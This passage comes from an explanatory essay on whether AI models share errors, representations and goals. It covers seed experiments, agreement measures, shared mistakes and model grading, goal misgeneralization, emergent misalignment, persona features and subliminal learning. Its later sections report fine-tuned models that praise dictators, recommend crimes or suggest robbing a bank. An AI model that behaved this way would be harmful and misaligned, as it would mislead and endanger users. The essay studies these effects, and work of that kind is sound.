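After pre-training, the copies' losses were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median copy got 89% of new examples right when the cities came from one group. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 copies reached 30%. Pre-training loss did little to identify those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 copies with the lowest loss. For most copies, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed.

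Yang and Park then tested whether representations were the cause. They trained two weak copies to reproduce a strong copy's activations in one layer, both before and during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the weak copies to reproduce the strong copy's predictions, agreement with the strong copy rose from 81% to about 84%, but accuracy on the mixed examples was only 7%. Two models can therefore agree on most of their pre-training data and still differ greatly in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

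Copying activations also helped in real language models. On a test that requires two steps of reasoning, one version of Pythia-160M improved from 25.6% to 40.3%, and the method also usually worked in the deep layers of Pythia-410M. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these experiments don't show how much the pre-training seed matters in the largest models.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree on many questions simply because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and that one model's successes are independent of the other's. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will match on 68%. If they in fact match on 85%, the agreement beyond chance is

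κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53,

where c_obs is the observed share of matches and c_exp is the share expected by chance. A kappa (κ) of 0 means that the models match no more often than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always match. The correction matters more for accurate models. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions, so an observed 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17.

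Geirhos and colleagues introduced this measure, called error consistency, in 2020 to compare image classifiers' mistakes with people's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) criticize the measure for treating two different wrong answers as a match and for ignoring how confident the models are.

Their own measure, CAPA, uses the same formula for kappa but calculates both terms differently. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with m options, the agreement expected by chance is

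p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer.

The two models that match on 85% of questions are both wrong on 12.5% of all questions. If each question has four options and each model always puts all its probability on one of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. When both models are wrong, they may choose the same wrong answer every time, which gives a CAPA of 0.57, or choose independently among the three wrong answers, which gives 0.33. Error consistency is 0.53 in both cases because it counts only whether each answer is right.

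Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

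### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, the average was 60%. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would match a third of the time. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. The chance rate is lower there because most questions had ten options.

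Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The two products may share a model.

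Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people who don't know the right answer tend to fall for the same ones. The figures show that the models' errors are far from independent, but not that the models are more alike than a group of people would be.

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, and all the models give the true answer to those. If a model scores 60%, one in eight of its supposed errors is a mistake in the key, and if it scores 90%, half of them are. Two accurate models would share many "errors" just because both were right. This concern is realistic, because McCoy and colleagues noted that some of the 526 examples that every copy of BERT got wrong were arguably mislabelled.

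Shared errors can still make a majority vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That percentage isn't directly comparable with Kim's, because it depends on how many options there are and how many models fail. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

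Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

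Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If every ranking were random, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But some of this gap is desirable, because good rankings should agree that some applicants are less suited to the job.

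### Answers to open-ended requests

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead used requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gathered 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, tested more than 70 language models on 100 of them, and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

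The researchers turned each answer into an embedding and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our".

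In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and probably a format. They therefore used Jiang's data to compare pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8.

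An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what we would expect if they had different ideas. The 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is harder to explain this way. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some extra similarity remains, because 61.2% of the pairs in one of Jiang's tests scored above 0.8. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas. However, the test measured how much individual models repeat themselves, so it provides little evidence about similarity between models.

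Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model gave its own distinctive answers, and about 22 of the 25 if the models were indistinguishable. We don't know what number to expect from 25 varied writers.

In the paper's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups on a two-dimensional map of the answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in answers from 43 of Jiang's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, and there were many other rare comparisons. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the corrected figures make the answers look more uniform. Time was also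 among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tested on newer models, which makes it a favourable example for showing uniformity.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be as uniform as the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This is better evidence that models are unusually uniform, though human answers to Jiang's requests are still missing.

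Some of the uniformity depends on how people phrase the request. Schaeffer's team asked the models to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that could be classified, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the share of answers that couldn't be classified roughly doubled.

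### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The seed experiments and the comparisons between companies seem to conflict more than they do, partly because they report agreement differently. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on about half the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Each copy recognised only about a quarter of the objects, and two independent networks with that accuracy would have disagreed on about 93% of the pictures. The table applies CAPA's correction to the team's figures, treating each network as certain of its top answer.

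| Network | Pictures | Accuracy | Disagreement | Disagreement if independent | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 42% | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 93% | 0.45 |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 26% | 0.75 |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 73% | 0.65 |

Copies that differ only in their seeds therefore agree far more than chance predicts, even on unfamiliar pictures, though less than on familiar ones. ObjectNet also has fewer categories, so the two sets aren't perfectly matched. BiT is a larger network whose copies all came from the same pre-trained model, which may be one reason they agree more.

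On swapped sentences, the copy of BERT that scored 0% and the one that scored 66% matched only on the 34% of examples that both got wrong. That is the agreement expected by chance from those scores, so their error consistency is exactly zero, even though the two copies agreed on most ordinary examples.

The comparisons by Kim and Goel used public exam-style questions. These are probably much closer to language models' training data than the swapped sentences were to BERT's fine-tuning examples. The comparisons show that models from different companies share mistakes on familiar kinds of question, but they are weaker evidence that the models would act alike in new situations, where even models trained with the same recipe can behave differently. A direct test would give the same familiar and unfamiliar questions to rival models and to several versions of one company's model trained from different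 random seeds. Similar activations wouldn't be enough to show that models act alike either, since Usama and Chang found slightly higher CKA between models when their answers differed than when they matched.

The stage of training matters too. McCoy's copies shared their pre-training, so only fine-tuning could make them differ. Yang and Park varied both stages and found that pre-training usually mattered more, except for copies on the border between success and failure, whose results depended on the fine-tuning seed. BERT may have been in a similar position on the swapped sentences, able to learn either word order or the word-overlap rule.

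Later training can also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. They didn't establish why, but companies could push different models towards the same behaviour by rewarding the same kinds of answer.

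## Can networks with similar representations have different goals?

Models from rival companies share many mistakes, but neither shared mistakes nor similar representations show that models have the same aims. For example, a network might represent each possible outcome by two activations, one for its subject and one for how desirable it is, and then pick the outcome with the highest second activation. If three outcomes are at (0, 1), (3, −2) and (5, 2), the network picks the third. A second network is identical except that its second activation has the opposite sign. It represents the same outcomes as (0, −1), (3, 2) and (5, −2), so it picks the second, which the first network ranked last.

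The distances between the outcomes are the same in both networks. Reflections don't affect CKA, RSA, the Procrustes distance or the nearest-neighbour score, so the two networks are perfectly similar by all four measures. Networks with opposite goals can therefore get perfect similarity scores, but the example doesn't show whether training tends to produce such pairs.

### Intelligence, goals and the goal slot

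In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in any environment, from a weak one, in which nearly every pairing is possible in at least some environment.

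Both versions leave open which pairings are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people easily mistake "few pairings are impossible" for "all pairings are about equally likely". People make the same mistake when they predict the outcome of training by counting possible minds.

In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to a different reading of the thesis, that a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while running. He accepts for the sake of argument that people could design an AI for any goal. Switching would be easy if the AI's goal were separate from its world model and planner, because one could replace the goal and leave the rest alone. But such an AI would have to keep a great deal of information that its current goal doesn't require. When developers train a whole network for one reward, it learns only what helps to earn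 that reward. A network trained to reach the exit of a maze doesn't need to represent the colour of the walls, so developers couldn't redirect it to look for red walls without more training.

If Millidge is right that goals shape representations, then two networks with similar representations are somewhat more likely to have similar goals. This inference is weaker for language models. Predicting text requires information about almost everything people write about, so pre-training gives a model representations that could serve many different goals.

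Some critics of the counting argument for scheming go further and deny that a network has any underlying goal. They think it has learned many habits for different situations, and that people describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal. Some people who worry about AI goals also don't assume that a network stores its goal in a separate part. *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, which treats directing a powerful AI at any goal at all as most of the problem, explicitly rejects that assumption. If there is no such part to inspect, researchers have to find out what a network does when circumstances change.

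### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

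In the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right do the same thing, so watching them there would not reveal that their goals differ. But agents trained from different seeds learned the same wrong goal, probably because "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin".

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels also made agents much more likely to seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it. The agents learned none of the vast number of strategies that would have worked in those training levels and failed elsewhere. But these were small networks playing a game with one obvious wrong goal, so the result is weak evidence about systems with many plausible goals.

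### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning a language model is a closer test, because it can change how the model behaves while leaving most of what it knows in place. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

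As a control, Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model responded to the apparent intention behind the code and not just the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. One version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

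The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the standard version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. The researchers think this is because the model already had a representation of the broader behaviour, which training only had to strengthen. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in a model that had been trained on insecure code. Presumably neither round of training changed the model's general knowledge much.

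### The same change in separate models

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different narrow data sets in 2025 and found that the misalignment corresponded to nearly the same direction in the activations each time. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting a model's average activations for acceptable answers from its average activations for misaligned ones. The similarity suggests that narrow training can't change a model's conduct in just any way. The same group later argued that models become broadly misaligned because training finds that solution more easily than a narrow one.

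Nadaf examined three versions of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The directions had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such versions also use the same parts of the network. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas randomly chosen top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

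They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports tips | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads therefore contribute to the behaviour, although the test used only nine prompts and a good deal of misalignment remained.

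In both studies, the three versions started from the same pretrained model, so they may have inherited what they share. Nadaf's other experiments support this. He had the original model read the same answers twice, once after being told the speaker was reckless and once after being told the speaker was careful, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking these directions throughout a later fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the recorded directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

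Blocking the directions also stopped Nadaf's model from learning the narrow task, so the method may have interfered with more than misalignment. When Nadaf repeated Betley's comparison, models trained on the security-course version gave *more* misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than models trained on plain insecure code (1.8–5.2%), so the effect of apparent intention may depend on the model.

### Characters learned in pre-training

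One explanation for these inherited directions is the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes it, pre-training teaches a language model to imitate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In that paper's experiments, fine-tuning a model on stories about human characters could pass their traits to the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar view, in which the assistant combines fragments of many speakers and could inherit values that nobody intended.

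*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the characters in 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from different points in pre-training. To find a direction for each trait, the team asked each copy to continue passages about someone with the trait, such as a man who means harm, and compared its activations with those for someone without it. They found working directions for some traits after only 0.22% of pre-training, and adding these early directions to the finished chat model still made it more evil or more sycophantic. Humour took much longer and had barely emerged by the end. The team found broadly the same pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

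A model can still represent a villain without behaving like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The model apparently has to learn that the *assistant* talks this way, not just that some characters do.

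Two companies that train on much the same text may therefore produce models that represent much the same characters, even if later training makes their assistants behave very differently. The representations do contain some information about how later training could go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

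### Do larger models prefer the same things?

The best-known evidence that models' goals are converging comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders, because answers can depend on which option comes first.

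They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. If outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², the predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

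Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models from different families also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pre-training data are responsible, but later training could also be responsible. Companies train their chat models to give answers that people approve of, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of pre-training.

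Random error could also produce part of the trend. Suppose every model has the same underlying preferences, but measured utilities correlate with those preferences at only 0.5 in small models and at 0.9 in large ones. If the errors are independent, the measured utilities of two small models will correlate at 0.25, and those of two large models at 0.81. The large models would look more alike only because they answer more consistently. They would still have similar preferences, but the trend would not be evidence that preferences converge as models grow.

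Models can also share preferences that people wouldn't endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's.

Critics often object that such preferences depend on how the question is worded. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for hotel features, then reworded the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were fairly stable, and GPT-4o's varied more. Llama 3.3 70B's varied so much that some estimates of what it would pay for features such as a view became negative. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording moderately affected the values models reported but hardly affected their decisions in concrete scenarios. It also found similar values in American and Chinese models.

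*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested which countries Llama 3.3 70B preferred when it wrote a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the type of writing shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing the request did. This effect is a more serious problem for Mazeika's conclusion than sensitivity to wording, because averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove it. A model may have one set of preferences when it answers a questionnaire as an assistant and another when it writes as someone else.

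Models that agree on broad questions can still differ on narrower ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their investment choices. Each model's choices were mostly consistent, but the estimates differed by nearly a factor of four between model families.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

Another way to test whether similar models acquire similar preferences is to give them the same lesson. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

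1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat" if it started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but Cloud's team found that the effect largely failed between different models. They showed mathematically that if teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated material, tends to move the student's weights in the direction that the teacher's moved. In a student with different starting weights, the changes that reproduce the numbers may be unrelated to cats.

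In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which kinds of sharing matter, using small Pythia models trained on the same text. They counted a run as a success if the student became more likely to name the animal than every control student, whose teacher had no special preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
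|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights can therefore help, but they aren't necessary. They made no difference among OLMo models trained on different text, where the success rate was 37% with or without them, compared with 86% when teacher and student were the same model.

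Tests also suggest that transfer between model families is weak or absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

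The effect is fragile even within one model. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a network's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues produced it that way in Pythia. It also depended on the introductory instructions. One Qwen student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instructions used in its training, but in 0.9% when tested with different ones.

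The Pythia results show that a high similarity score can reveal little about which preferences a model will learn. *Towards Universality* found that changing the seed only slightly weakened the match between features in Pythia-160M. In Pythia models of this size, though, the same kind of change reduced successful transfer of a liking for cats from 97% of runs to 19%. Such a liking is hardly a goal in Bostrom's sense, but if similar features don't ensure that two models learn the same preference from the same data, they are weak grounds for expecting the models to share more important aims.

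### Reading goals from particular directions

Researchers can learn more about a network's goals from its representations when they know which part to examine. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for ones that became more active after training on bad advice. One, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. They could also tell aligned and misaligned versions apart by how much the most relevant features had changed on a single prompt.

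A score such as CKA, which is dominated by a few large directions, could easily miss a change like this. But Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for and could compare each version with the model it came from. Two models from different companies have no common original, and researchers have no obvious direction to look for if nobody has yet seen the goal in the models' behaviour.
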